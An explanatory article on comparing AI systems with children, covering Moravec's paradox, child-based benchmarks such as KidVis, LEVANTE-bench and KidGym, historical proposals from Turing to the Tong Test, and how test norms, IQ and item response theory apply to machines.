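# Testing machine intelligence against human children: which tasks are valid and what they reveal

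## What does it mean to test a machine against a child?

Since 1950, researchers have proposed judging artificial intelligence (AI) by what children can do. They usually give a machine a task that children of a certain age can manage, such as counting objects, following a story or tying a shoelace, and compare its results with the children's. AI systems that do well on examinations for adults often fail at things most six-year-olds find easy.

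One example is following a line with the eye, as in puzzles where the solver has to find where one of several entwined lines ends. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave puzzles of this kind to three children aged six and seven and to 20 AI models, along with shapes to find among crossing lines and grids of scrambled numbers to find in order. The children averaged 95.78 out of 100 across these tasks, which the paper calls visual tracking. GPT-5 scored 48.00. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models with 50.67, though some of those points were probably luck because the questions were multiple choice. The models ran on default settings, with no worked examples. The results are from January 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

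The systems in that study are vision-language models. A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text and can then answer questions and follow instructions. A vision-language model also takes images as input. KidVis is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems.

A conclusion drawn from a benchmark score is valid to the degree that evidence supports it. GPT-5's score of 48.00 describes its performance on 150 questions, and the conclusion that it sees worse than a six-year-old needs more support than that score alone. The same caution applies when models do well. In an article on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, Texas A&M (2026) points out that people wrote such exams for a different kind of learner, so a high score does not necessarily measure intelligence in a machine.

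### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists noticed the pattern in the 1980s. Hans Moravec (1988) wrote in *Mind Children* that it is "comparatively easy" to get computers to adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to make them perceive and move about as well as a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Arithmetic was the extreme case of a task that is easy for computers. In 1873 William Shanks published pi to 707 places after years of work by hand, but every digit past the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a new computer produced more than a billion places during a few months of testing. By contrast, Moravec explained in an earlier article, *Robots That Rove*, that programs for mobile robots are unusually hard to get right because a robot can wander through a varied world until it meets the very situation in which its plan fails.

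The usual explanation is that recognising a face or walking across a room feels effortless because evolution has refined those skills over millions of years. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly and with many mistakes, so a machine has less to match. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky added that people are least aware of what their minds do best, which may be why engineers kept underestimating how hard those skills are to reproduce.

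This is plausible but loose. It gives no estimate of how much harder the old skills should be, or for how long, and many failures have more immediate explanations. Wang and colleagues suspect that models lose track of a line because the standard design cuts an image into patches, which breaks up the line. Chen, Xie and colleagues, in *BabyVision* (2026), think that models turn shapes into something like rough verbal descriptions and lose the exact curve that a person would match by eye. Both explanations are informed guesses based on the models' failures, but if either is right, the problem lies in a design that engineers can change. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, note that special-purpose vision networks can do very well at mental rotation (recognising a shape after turning it), although every general model they tested scored near chance.

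The gap can also narrow quickly. In September 2025 the best model scored 13.3% on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks with hands, while people scored 89.1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, put the best model at 50.1% and people at 90.1%. Moravec's "difficult or impossible" now looks too strong, even if he was right about which skills would come late.

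### Why use children as the standard?

One reason is breadth. A program can beat a Go champion and be unable to do anything else, whereas a small child can do a little of almost everything, including with unfamiliar objects. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes inviting a two-year-old on stage during a talk and holding up a key she had never seen. She looked puzzled, then told him, with some scorn, that it was a key. A child of that age will also recognize a very oddly shaped chair as a chair, and can see that a rock would do to sit on.

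Brooks wants researchers to aim for children's abilities but does not want them to set a test, because people may confuse performance, what a system does on a particular test, with competence, what it is able to do. Competitions reward performance, and entrants learn to game the rules. Brooks would rather have generally informed people judge the machine after spending a long time with both it and children of the right age. The worry is fair, but the remedy is hard to use because two such people may disagree and would have no agreed way to settle it. Most researchers therefore use tests and accept the risk that scores may not match ability.

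Other researchers look for abilities that models lack. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google benchmark, has 544 elementary prompts in families of four near-identical tasks. One task is to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try. They scored between 80.5% and 92.4% when a model had to get every variant right on every repeat. The top model was GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

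A model that usually gets such tasks right has at least some of the ability but uses it unreliably. Failing the same way every time is more worrying. The AI company Elorian gives an example in *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), where models see a photograph of library shelving and are asked whether two more white books would fit. The books would fit in the existing gaps, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT 6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each answered no on all three tries.

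Fault-finding tests of this sort favor tasks that models fail. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. That is sensible for finding faults, but the benchmark cannot show how common such faults are among simple tasks in general. It also compares models with what most people can do, and what seems obvious to an adult is a poor guide to what a six-year-old can do.

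Psychologists have a different reason for the comparison, which is to understand children. In *Scientific American* in 2017, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik described the puzzle of how a small boy called Augie gets from nothing but light on the retina and disturbances in the air to predictions about plant-eating dinosaurs, with little help from teachers or parents. If a machine could do the same from the same input, its workings might suggest how Augie does it. Tan and colleagues hope that vision-language models can help in this way, for instance by showing which behaviour could come from experience and powerful statistical learning alone, and which might have to be innate. For this purpose a machine has to resemble children, including in the mistakes they make, so one that outscores every child is not much use.

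### Comparing scores, errors and learning

"As good as a six-year-old" can mean that a machine gets the same score as the child, that it makes the same mistakes, or that it learns the same things from the same experience. These claims need different evidence, but people often confuse them.

Most benchmarks compare only scores, which are the easiest thing to compare. Tan and colleagues compared more than scores. They used six tasks from a set that psychologists had already checked on children: mathematics, vocabulary, sentence understanding, mental rotation, theory of mind (working out what others believe, want and feel) and matrix reasoning, where the child picks the missing piece of a pattern. They used data from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. Each model answered every English item at least ten times, with the answer options reshuffled between runs. Measured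 by accuracy alone, the models did fairly well at language and mathematics and badly at mental rotation and matrix reasoning.

The researchers then asked whether the same items were hard for children and models, and found only weak agreement. Children were relatively good at addition and weak at fractions and multiplication, while the models had most trouble counting objects in a picture. In mental rotation, children found flat shapes easier than solid ones, and the models found the reverse. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics item in the analysis right, so they had no mathematics errors to compare with the children's.

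Comparing which wrong answers children and models choose is a finer check than comparing accuracy alone. In an invented example, 60% of children choose the right answer, A, while 30% choose B and 5% each choose C and D. A model that chooses A 60% of the time, B and C 5% each, and D 30% has the same accuracy as the children but makes quite different errors. Tan and colleagues measured this kind of difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is calculated by multiplying the children's proportion for each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of that proportion to the model's, then adding up the results. Identical patterns give zero, and the invented model gets about 0.45, using natural logarithms.

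In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models came closest to the children of lowest ability, who were often the youngest, and larger models came closer to more able children. But a child and a small model that are both guessing will spread their answers across the options, so they would match on this measure even if they had nothing else in common. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that models develop as children do when they get larger.

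Comparing learning is much harder, because the experimenter has to know what each learner started with. Brooks gives the example of a two-year-old who, after seeing one drawing or toy of a giraffe, will recognise giraffes in any form. Nobody can repeat this with a commercial model, because its training pictures almost certainly include many giraffes. Language models also take in far more language than any child hears, and far less of other kinds of experience. Tan and colleagues could not compare learning because they had no access to suitable models trained on children's own experience. In addition, no major developer of vision-language models had released copies saved partway through training, which would show how a model's abilities develop.

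### How testers score children

A child's test gives a raw score, usually the number of correct answers. This score means little on its own, since 30 correct answers may be excellent at age six and poor at age ten. Test makers therefore give the test to a large sample of children and record the distribution of scores at each age, called the norm. Testers then compare each child's score with the norm for that child's age.

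There are two common ways to do so. Mental age is the age at which the average child gets a given score. IQ, in its modern form, places a child among others of the same age:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − mean) / SD

Here x is the child's raw score, the mean is the average score for that age, and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores at that age spread around the average. A child at the average gets 100. Each standard deviation above the average adds 15 points, and each one below subtracts 15.

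Suppose six-year-olds average 24 on a test, with a standard deviation of 6, and ten-year-olds average 42, with a standard deviation of 8. A six-year-old who scores 30 is one standard deviation above the average and has an IQ of 115, ahead of about 84% of children that age if scores follow the usual bell curve. A ten-year-old who scores 30 is one and a half standard deviations below the average and has an IQ of 77.5, ahead of only about 7%. If average scores rise steadily between the two ages, both children have a mental age of about seven years and four months.

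If a language model also scores 30, its mental age on this test is also seven years and four months, though that may not hold on other tests. Its IQ could be 115 or 77.5, depending on the age group it is compared with, and someone has to choose that group because a model has no age in the relevant sense. Readers therefore can't interpret a machine's IQ without knowing which group was chosen.

The norm also has to be good enough for the comparison. The results from the three children in KidVis leave little doubt that GPT-5 was far behind on visual tracking, but three children are too few to show how much six-year-olds differ from one another. The children also got nearly everything right, as older children presumably would, so a score of 95 there would not show whether a model matched a six-year-old or a sixteen-year-old.

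Many modern tests do without a simple count of right answers, because children do not all see the same questions. The tasks in LEVANTE-bench adapt to the child, so that a five-year-old is spared fractions and a twelve-year-old is not bored. Half marks on hard items then mean more than half marks on easy ones. To put everyone on one scale, testers use item response theory, which estimates an ability θ for each child and a difficulty δ for each item. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

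P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

A child whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a child one unit above it has about a 73% chance. The version for LEVANTE adds a minimum probability to account for lucky guesses, which is 25% on a question with four options.

A tester could estimate θ for a machine in the same way. The estimate would be comparable with a child's only under measurement invariance, meaning that the test relates to the underlying ability in the same way for children and machines. Tan and colleagues reported plain accuracy for their models. They suspect from the mismatches in fractions, counting and rotation that some items work differently for machines.

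## Who has proposed children as the standard, and what did they ask machines to do?

Most AI researchers who proposed children as a standard named an age and described some things a child of that age can do, but they gave no norms and left the scoring for later. The idea of modeling a machine on a child is older than these proposals and at first had nothing to do with testing.

### Turing's child machine and McCarthy's well-designed child

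In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing then asked how to program a machine to play it well. He thought a billion binary digits of storage would be enough. He estimated that sixty people, working at his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, could write the program in fifty years if they discarded none of their work, and he wanted a quicker method.

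Turing proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing likened this to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a way to fix it.

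Turing assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child, though the lessons would have to differ. A machine without legs could not go out and fill the coal scuttle, and at school the other children would make fun of it. One way to teach it was by reward and punishment, so that it repeated actions that were rewarded and avoided those that were punished. Turing had taught a simple machine a few things this way, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to count it a success. He also saw that rewards and punishments carry very little information. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one of about a million possibilities, which is far too few to convey a poem, so the teacher would also need a language.

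Turing did not specify an age for his child machine or any tasks it should perform. He intended the imitation game for the adult machine it would become, and would judge the child machine only by whether it learned better than the previous version.

He also left open how much to build into the machine, which could start as simple as possible or with a complete system of logical inference. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wanted to build in a lot. In a draft about John Locke, the philosopher who held that people have no innate ideas, McCarthy (1979) considered whether a computer experiment could show if Locke was right. A program that started with no innate ideas and learned what people know would vindicate Locke. Failed attempts would prove little, because a cleverer researcher might still succeed.

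McCarthy (1997), in *The Well-Designed Child*, argued that evolution has prepared children for a world of lasting objects. They are probably predisposed to assume that an object still exists when nobody can see it and that it moves along a continuous path. Some psychologists hold that people have expectations about objects, space, number and agents from early infancy, and call these core knowledge. François Chollet later built his ARC puzzles around core knowledge. In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2007) listed what a robot child should be able to do: tell appearance from reality, recognize the parts of an object, work backward from a goal to the steps it needs, and reflect on its own thinking. Children begin to reflect on their own thinking by age three and do it well by five.

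McCarthy's most definite challenge came from an experiment on two-month-old babies that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke repeated in 1993. One group watched, until they were bored, as an object went behind a screen and a second object came out the other side, timed as if the first had hit it. They were then shown two versions of the event without the screen, one in which the first object struck the second and one in which it stopped short but the second moved off anyway. These babies looked longer at the version without a collision, while babies who had not seen the earlier scene looked at both versions for the same time. McCarthy concluded that the first group had inferred the hidden collision, using innate expectations about how things move. The evidence doesn't quite show that these expectations are innate, since the babies may have learned them in their first two months.

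McCarthy wanted a robot baby that could do the same "honestly". It could start out knowing about collisions and about hidden objects, but not with knowledge that combined the two. This is a good condition because it limits what the programmer may put in, and most later proposals have no similar limit. He admitted that he had some ideas but not even a sketch of a design. A journal version, *The well-designed child*, appeared in 2009. Testing machines with experiments made for infants eventually attracted funding. Moore, Oakes and colleagues (2022) describe how the evaluators of Machine Common Sense, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA, use work on infant cognition to test AI systems.

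### Sloman's ladder

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, aimed for a robot with many of the abilities of a child between two and five, who can talk, handle objects and ask for help, and can still grow up in almost any culture. He thought researchers should start there rather than with a newborn, because they learn little about a newborn's mind by watching it. If they first worked out what kind of mind can do everything a five-year-old does, they would know what a newborn's mind must be able to become.

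DARPA's director had asked in November 2002 for metrics of progress toward such systems. In his notes *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project* (last updated in 2007), Sloman proposed scenarios instead, each a sort of short film script in which the robot shows some ability. His worked example is about fetching a box from a high shelf, and he calls the robot "the child" throughout.

1. A ladder is already in place. The child climbs it, picks up the box and climbs down.
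2. The box is too far to one side. The child finds this out at the top, climbs down, moves the ladder sideways and tries again.
3. Someone has left the ladder on the other side of the room. The child drags it over, props it up and fetches the box.
4. Someone asks the child on the way up why it is climbing. It answers something like "To get the box".
5. Someone asks why it is moving the ladder, and it gives a sensible reply.
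6. Someone asks whether the ladder would be safe with its foot right up against the wall. The child says no and can explain why.
7. Someone asks what would happen if the foot were further from the wall. The child may answer that the top would be lower, perhaps too low, or that the ladder might be unsafe. The follow-up question in each case is why.
8. Another child's ladder is too short to reach the shelf at a safe angle. The robot child suggests moving the foot closer to the wall and offers to hold it. If someone asks why holding it helps, the answer should be about the ladder tipping over, since slipping is no longer the danger.
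9. There is no ladder, only rungs, rails with holes in them and a mallet. The child builds a ladder and uses it.
10. The rungs fit loosely. The child puts the ladder together but refuses to climb it.
11. Someone asks why, and the child explains the danger.
12. Someone asks what would make it safe. The child suggests nails, glue or something to wedge the rungs in place.
13. With practice, the child becomes quicker and more fluent at all of this.

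In a variant of the steps with loose rungs, the robot watches someone else about to climb, realizes the person could get hurt, and warns them.

The questions matter as much as the climbing. "To get to the top of the ladder" would be a true but poor answer at step 4, and Sloman wants designers to work out what a child must understand to see that. At step 5 the right answer depends on the surroundings. If another ladder stands closer to the box, the child may need to say that the closer ladder looks unsafe or has just been painted. Sloman used the term "meta-scenarios" for scenes in which the robot explains what it did or what it might have done differently. As far as he knew, no robot then in existence could handle them.

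One scene proves little, because countless different mechanisms could produce the same behavior. Sloman therefore proposed using hundreds or even thousands of scenes and requiring that nobody program or train the robot for each one separately. The ladder story leaves out much of ordinary childhood. It has no water, mud or glue, nothing bends, nobody competes or bargains, and the robot is never angry or in a hurry. A full set would include dressing dolls, washing a dog, cleaning up spilled powder and discussing what to do about a naughty child.

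For funders who insisted on a number, he suggested arranging about 200 scenarios roughly by difficulty and giving points for them. A project might aim for 10 points after one year, 40 after three, 60 after five and 200 after ten. He warned that any single number would be misleading because it combines many different abilities.

More importantly, Sloman gave no figures for how many children of each age manage each step. At step 7 he wondered how many adults could explain why the top of the ladder gets lower. Building a ladder with a mallet also seems hard for a four-year-old. A robot that completed all thirteen steps would be impressive, but without those figures nobody could say what age it had reached. The scenarios had some influence as research plans. Sloman reports that the European CoSy project, due to start in September 2004, and the Roboverse project at MIT adopted some of the ideas.

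### Brooks's four goals

Where Sloman wrote scripts, Brooks has kept to levels of ability and refused to turn them into tests. Two of his four goals were in place by 2005, when he headed MIT's main AI laboratory. Spinney, in *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, reported that he wanted robots with the dexterity of a six-year-old and a toddler's skill at recognizing objects. Robots had become fairly good at finding their way around, he told her, but none of them handled things or understood the objects they met outside the laboratory. All four goals for a robot appear in The Kurzweil Library's *Sizing up the coming robotics revolution* (2007), which quotes an interview from that May:

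- to recognize objects as well as a two-year-old
- to understand language as well as a four-year-old
- to use its hands as skillfully as a six-year-old
- to understand other people as well as an eight-year-old

At that time Brooks offered them as research topics that would let robots do more. In 2018 he repeated them, almost word for word, to answer how anyone would know that AI was getting closer to general intelligence.

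Brooks described the abilities he wanted machines to match at each age. Besides recognizing chairs and keys, a two-year-old sees that an object keeps its color when the light changes. A four-year-old takes turns in a conversation, can tell who a remark is meant for without hearing a name, can understand a strong accent on first hearing it, and can tell a lie and try to hide it. Six-year-olds judge by eye whether they can lift an object with one hand, with two, or only by hugging it to the chest, and they shape their hand as they reach for it. They tie shoelaces, eat with chopsticks, dress themselves and their dolls, and can safely pick up a cat. Brooks wrote that no robot at the time could do any of these manual tasks in a new place with unfamiliar objects.

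For the eight-year-old, he describes the false-belief task. A child and another person see a toy elephant in box A. After the other person leaves, the experimenter moves the elephant to box B and asks the child where the other person will look for it on coming back. A child who says box A understands that someone can believe something that is no longer true.

This is a performance test, which is what Brooks wanted to avoid. He calls his goals "unambiguous levels of competence", but contradicts this a few lines later by describing competence as a "much fuzzier notion" than performance. He had reason to fear contests, because chatbots with little or no intelligence ended up winning Turing test tournaments. But without an agreed test, no one can say when AI has met his goals, and they have worked better as a reminder of what robots still lack.

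### From preschool to the coffee test

Ben Goertzel works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities. He thought that people would recognize a human-level system fairly easily but would have trouble measuring progress toward one. *AGI Intelligence Testing* (Goertzel, 2008) proposed two kinds of test. In one, systems would try to succeed in existing online education. In the other, the AGI Preschool Tests, a system would control a robot or a simulated body in a world like the everyday one. *AGI Preschool* (Bugaj and Goertzel, 2009) turned the second idea into an environment for both teaching and testing, loosely modeled on a human preschool.

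A review on a University of Texas at Arlington website, *Paper Summary*, describes a preschool curriculum for machines that covers language, social skills, logic and mathematics, nonverbal communication, spatial skills and handling objects. People would take part through avatars in virtual reality so that the machine could learn from them. The reviewer liked the attention to how a system acquires its skills but objected that the tests assume the machine can use language, when learning to talk is the main problem and comes earlier. "Preschool" describes the setting more than the difficulty, since many adults would struggle with some of the tasks, such as writing a set of instructions, analyzing how a machine works, reviewing a piece of music and counseling another person.

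Goertzel wrote notes on using the WPPSI, the main IQ test for young children, to measure early AGI systems. The test's norms would have allowed researchers to compare the systems' scores with children's, though this would also have raised the question of whether the test measures the same thing in both.

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) includes preschool in a longer series of possible tests for machines. Goertzel was one of its twelve authors, and much of it came out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. The paper charts human development along two axes. One follows the stages of the psychologist Jean Piaget, from the senses and movements of infancy to the abstract reasoning that begins in adolescence. The other, based on Lev Vygotsky, covers what children gain from other people and their culture.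 The possible tests on this chart include learning unfamiliar video games, attending preschool, working through the grade-school reading curriculum and making coffee in a stranger's house.

The preschool tasks are more concrete than those of 2009. In one, a teacher bends the robot's body into a position, and the robot has to stand up normally and then return to the position from memory. Another is a false-belief task with a red ball and two boxes. Brooks describes a similar task for age eight, so these proposals match tasks to ages only loosely. In a third, a machine learns to build a block structure, such as a pyramid, by imitation and rewards. It passes if it learns faster when the teacher also explains in words. Because this test compares the machine with itself, it shows whether the machine benefits from instruction even if nobody knows how fast a child would learn.

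The coffee test comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted in 2007 that any robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In Adams and colleagues' version, the robot knocks at the door of a household with no link to its makers. It explains itself, finds the kitchen, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. It also has to cope with a wrong door or a missing part, such as the top of a coffee pot, which a percolator needs but a drip pot can work without.

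Adams and colleagues considered making coffee in an unfamiliar home a task for a ten-year-old. They estimated that a child who spent a week watching and practicing in various homes could then do it in the vast majority of others. They gave no data, though the estimate would be easy enough to check with real children. They also thought the test very hard to cheat, since the only economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore. That is a guess about engineering costs, and a company that wanted a robot only to make coffee might find another way.

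Adams and colleagues welcomed the idea of a contest but doubted that one could cover everything on their chart, partly because it would have to order the tasks and so would appeal to some researchers more than others. They suggested gauging progress by counting how many of fourteen areas of human ability a system covered. Good results on tasks covering 25% of the areas would be interesting progress, 50% very substantial progress, and 90% would mean that the system was almost there. However, "good results" has no fixed meaning without norms, and they left most of the tasks and their scoring to later work. *PERI.2 Goes to PreSchool and Beyond, in Search of AGI* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2023) returned to the preschool idea. But according to *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (Stefik and Price, 2023), the general approach of raising a machine through childlike stages remained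 outside the mainstream of AI.

### The Tong Test

The most elaborate proposal of this kind is Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, named after the Chinese character for "general". They objected to fixed lists of tasks. If a hundred tasks are not enough to show general intelligence, a hundred and one won't be either. Their test therefore takes place in a simulated home where a computer can generate new tasks without end. They define a task as

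T = (φ_initial, φ_target)

where φ_initial is the set of all situations in which the task can start and φ_target is the set of all situations that count as finishing it. To set the task of filling a cup, the first set contains every scene in which the cup is empty, and the second every scene in which it is full. The room, the cup and everything else can change from one run to the next. Because the scenes are new each time, a developer cannot simply train a system on the answers.

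The test covers vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning, with five levels in each. Clearing a table might need level 2 in vision and level 3 in movement and reasoning. A sixth scale covers values, and for this one the tester gives no instructions. For example, a cup stands at the edge of a table, and the tester watches whether the machine moves it to safety. The result is six numbers, the highest level the machine reached on each scale.

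Peng and colleagues based the levels on a mix of milestones from infant tests, the opinions of AI experts and how AI has developed, so a level does not correspond to any age. If a model lacks one of the abilities, such as movement, the platform supplies it from a built-in library, and the score then partly reflects the library. In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, Goertzel said the test looked reasonable, but that people should treat such tests as useful tools rather than definitive measurements.

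Some of the same researchers introduced ages in a follow-up. *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) set out to measure a machine's "cognitive age" using data on human development. It has eight tasks, such as packing a suitcase, tidying a desk and solving puzzles, based on the abilities of five- and six-year-olds. People can do the same tasks in virtual reality with motion tracking, which allows a direct comparison with machines.

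The researchers gave the tasks to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Qwen and Doubao, 10 to 15 times each, after adding software that let the models see and act in the simulated home. In simpler tasks, such as understanding what a button does, the models came close to the baseline score of 30 out of 100. They did worse at puzzles and at cleaning a room, and better at tasks that relied more on language, such as choosing a gift. GPT-4o led on five of the eight tasks. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 date from 2024, so the models tested were far behind those of late 2026. The scores also depend on the added software, because a model could identify where a puzzle piece belonged and still fail if its simulated hand put the piece down badly.

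### Adult jobs and the missing teenagers

Other researchers have proposed paid work as the standard instead of children's abilities. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, argued that human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people are paid to do. His lecture slides present this "employment" test alongside the Turing test and list jobs including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, and maid and housekeeping cleaner. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, proposed a similar test in *How to test for artificial general intelligence* (2026). The test subject, either a computer or a skilled professional, works with a web browser, Zoom and other ordinary software.

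The employment test is practical because workplaces already have ways to judge whether someone is doing a job properly. It is much less useful for measuring early progress, since a six-year-old would fail at nearly every job on the list despite having far more general ability than any machine of 2005. It can also overstate general ability, because a system might become an excellent programmer and still be unable to clean a room. Nilsson wanted people to pass the test by building systems that start with few built-in abilities and can then be taught, rather than a separate program for each job. This is close to Turing's plan, in which childhood is also a way of building the machine and the test comes after the teaching.

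Adolescents fall between these two groups, and very few proposals name them. Yann LeCun has often compared machines with a seventeen-year-old learning to drive, but as an example, not a worked-out test. Peng, He and colleagues compare the second phase of their scheme, in which a system masters a field such as mathematics or Go, to adolescents learning specialized subjects, but all eight tasks they ran are for younger children. According to the research institute MIRI, Goertzel suggested in 2012 that a robot would count as an AGI once it could enroll in a university, take classes as people do and get its degree. That would test it against students at the very end of adolescence. *Paper Summary* mentions a chatbot that fooled the judges of a Turing-style contest by posing as a teenager still learning English, which gave it an excuse for odd answers.

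The high-school scenario of Adams and colleagues comes closest to a test against adolescents. An AI student joins a real class, appearing as an avatar on a big screen at the front. It gets the same textbook as the other students and has to work from simple problems to advanced ones using the book's methods. The testers also look at how it solves problems, ask the other students what they think of it, and check whether its presence affects how much they learn. This design has an advantage over the others because the machine and the adolescents study the same material with the same teacher over the same period. But the machine receives the lesson as ready-made symbols, and hidden staff may do its seeing and listening, so earning the same marks as its classmates would not show whether it could follow the lesson by seeing and hearing it as they do.

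## How do AI systems score on intelligence and school tests made for children?

Children's IQ tests have norms, unlike Sloman's scenarios and Brooks's goals. The makers of the WPPSI, the preschool test that Goertzel wanted to use on early AGI systems, reportedly tested 1,700 American children for its third edition. In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) gave the verbal part of that edition to a machine.

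### ConceptNet and the verbal IQ of a four-year-old

The researchers tested a compressed version of ConceptNet 4, a database of everyday facts that a group at MIT had collected from people on the web. Each fact links two concepts by one of about twenty relations, as in "a fawn is a deer". The compression starts with a huge table that has a row for each concept and a column for each thing that might be true of it, and uses a standard mathematical method to reduce the table to its 500 strongest patterns.

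ConceptNet could not take the test unaided, so the researchers wrote just under 500 lines of code to put the questions to it. For "Why do we shower?", the code picked out the concepts in the question, found the facts that fitted them best and discarded any whose relation could not answer a "why" question. The top answer was that showering causes one to become clean. At first the system answered "blue" to almost every question about color, because the database ties "blue" closely to "color", and the researchers had to write a special routine for those questions.

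The researchers developed all this on their own questions and then ran the real test questions. The real questions are confidential, so the examples below are invented. The scores are scaled for a child of exactly four, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. Strict scoring counts only the system's top answer, and relaxed scoring counts the best of its top five.

| Subtest | Example | Strict | Relaxed |
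|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 13 | 14 |
| Similarities | Pen and pencil are both ___ | 13 | 19 |
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 10 | 11 |
| Word Reasoning | You can see through it. It is square and you can open it. | 7 | 7 |
| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 7 | 7 |

On the standard combination of three subtests, ConceptNet had a verbal IQ of 100 compared with four-year-olds, 88 compared with five-year-olds and 72 compared with seven-year-olds. Two short conference reports in 2013 were titled *Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System*. In the full paper, Ohlsson and colleagues reject the idea that ConceptNet has a four-year-old's verbal abilities, mainly because its scores varied so much between subtests. The examiner may choose which three subtests to combine, and ConceptNet ranked from the 21st to the 79th percentile of four-year-olds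 depending on that choice.

The system was weakest at Comprehension, which consists mostly of "why" questions. It earned just two points, but the norms for four-year-olds on this subtest are so low that this was only one standard deviation below average. Asked why people put on sunscreen in summer, it replied, in effect, that sunscreen is used for a box. Such questions required the system to build an explanation, not just look up a fact. Its mistakes were also unlike a child's. Given three clues to "lion", including that it is a big yellowish-brown cat, its top five answers were dog, farm, creature, home and cat.

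An update that added only about 5% more concepts to the system lowered its strict Similarities score from 19 to 13, or from three standard deviations above the average to one.

The four-year-old label looks even odder beside an earlier result. In 1964 Thomas Evans published a program for visual analogy problems from an IQ test, and its versions scored from just below the median ninth-grader to just above the median twelfth-grader. Evans wrote his program for one kind of problem, whereas ConceptNet's developers had probably never thought about the WPPSI. The lower score fifty years later therefore doesn't show that AI fell from late adolescence to age four.

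### KidGym: games modeled on the Wechsler scales

The WPPSI is one of the Wechsler scales, a family of IQ tests that also includes the WISC for school-age children. *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents KidGym, a benchmark of 12 small computer games that draws on the WPPSI. KidGym keeps the idea of testing separate abilities but uses new tasks, because a language model can't physically stack blocks and its speed depends largely on the hardware.

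In each game the model sees a picture of a scene and chooses an action from a list, such as picking up an apple. Six games each aim at one of five abilities:

- execution: put each item in the basket of the right color
- memory: pick out objects that were on display a moment ago
- learning: rank animals by a made-up rule, such as that faster animals are heavier
- planning: collect keys to unlock the doors in a maze
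- perception reasoning: find the missing piece of an animal picture or of an abstract pattern (two games)

The other six games each combine two abilities. One is a maze in which the model also has to remember which chest holds a diamond. Like the Tong Test's generated scenes, the random layouts reduce the risk of contamination (test items appearing in a model's training data).

Ye and colleagues ran 100 rounds of every game at each of three difficulty levels. They gave the models no worked examples and gave credit for a round only if the model found the best solution. The ability scores below give the hardest level half the weight. All three models are from 2025 and were the strongest in the study.

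| Ability | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | University students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 95 | 100 | 95 | 96 |
| Memory | 67 | 70 | 67 | 99 |
| Learning | 84 | 79 | 80 | 99 |
| Planning | 30 | 31 | 30 | 97 |
| Perception reasoning | 46 | 48 | 43 | 100 |

The paper prints GPT-5's learning score as 98, but its own formula and results give 84, so the printed figure is probably a slip.

The models did much better with pictures of things they could name than with abstract patterns. At the easiest level, o3 found the missing piece of an animal 83% of the time. With abstract patterns, the best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, while guessing would give 25%. The models also did badly at counting. They had to collect an exact number of items from piles of one to three, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 72% of the time at the easiest level and 19% at the hardest. Models often mistook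 a small cluster for a single object. Sharper pictures, which the students did not need, helped some models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score at the easiest level rose from 54% to 79% with 50% higher resolution, so its low score came partly from how well it could see the piles.

The planning scores depend heavily on the instructions. Ye and colleagues' figures show that when o3 was told to reason step by step, its success rose from 27% to 73% on the hardest maze and from 5% to 71% on the hardest version of the maze with the hidden diamond, although they write that the instruction made no substantial difference. With the same instruction, o3 succeeded only 47% of the time on the easiest hidden-diamond version, so the levels may not run from easy to hard for a model.

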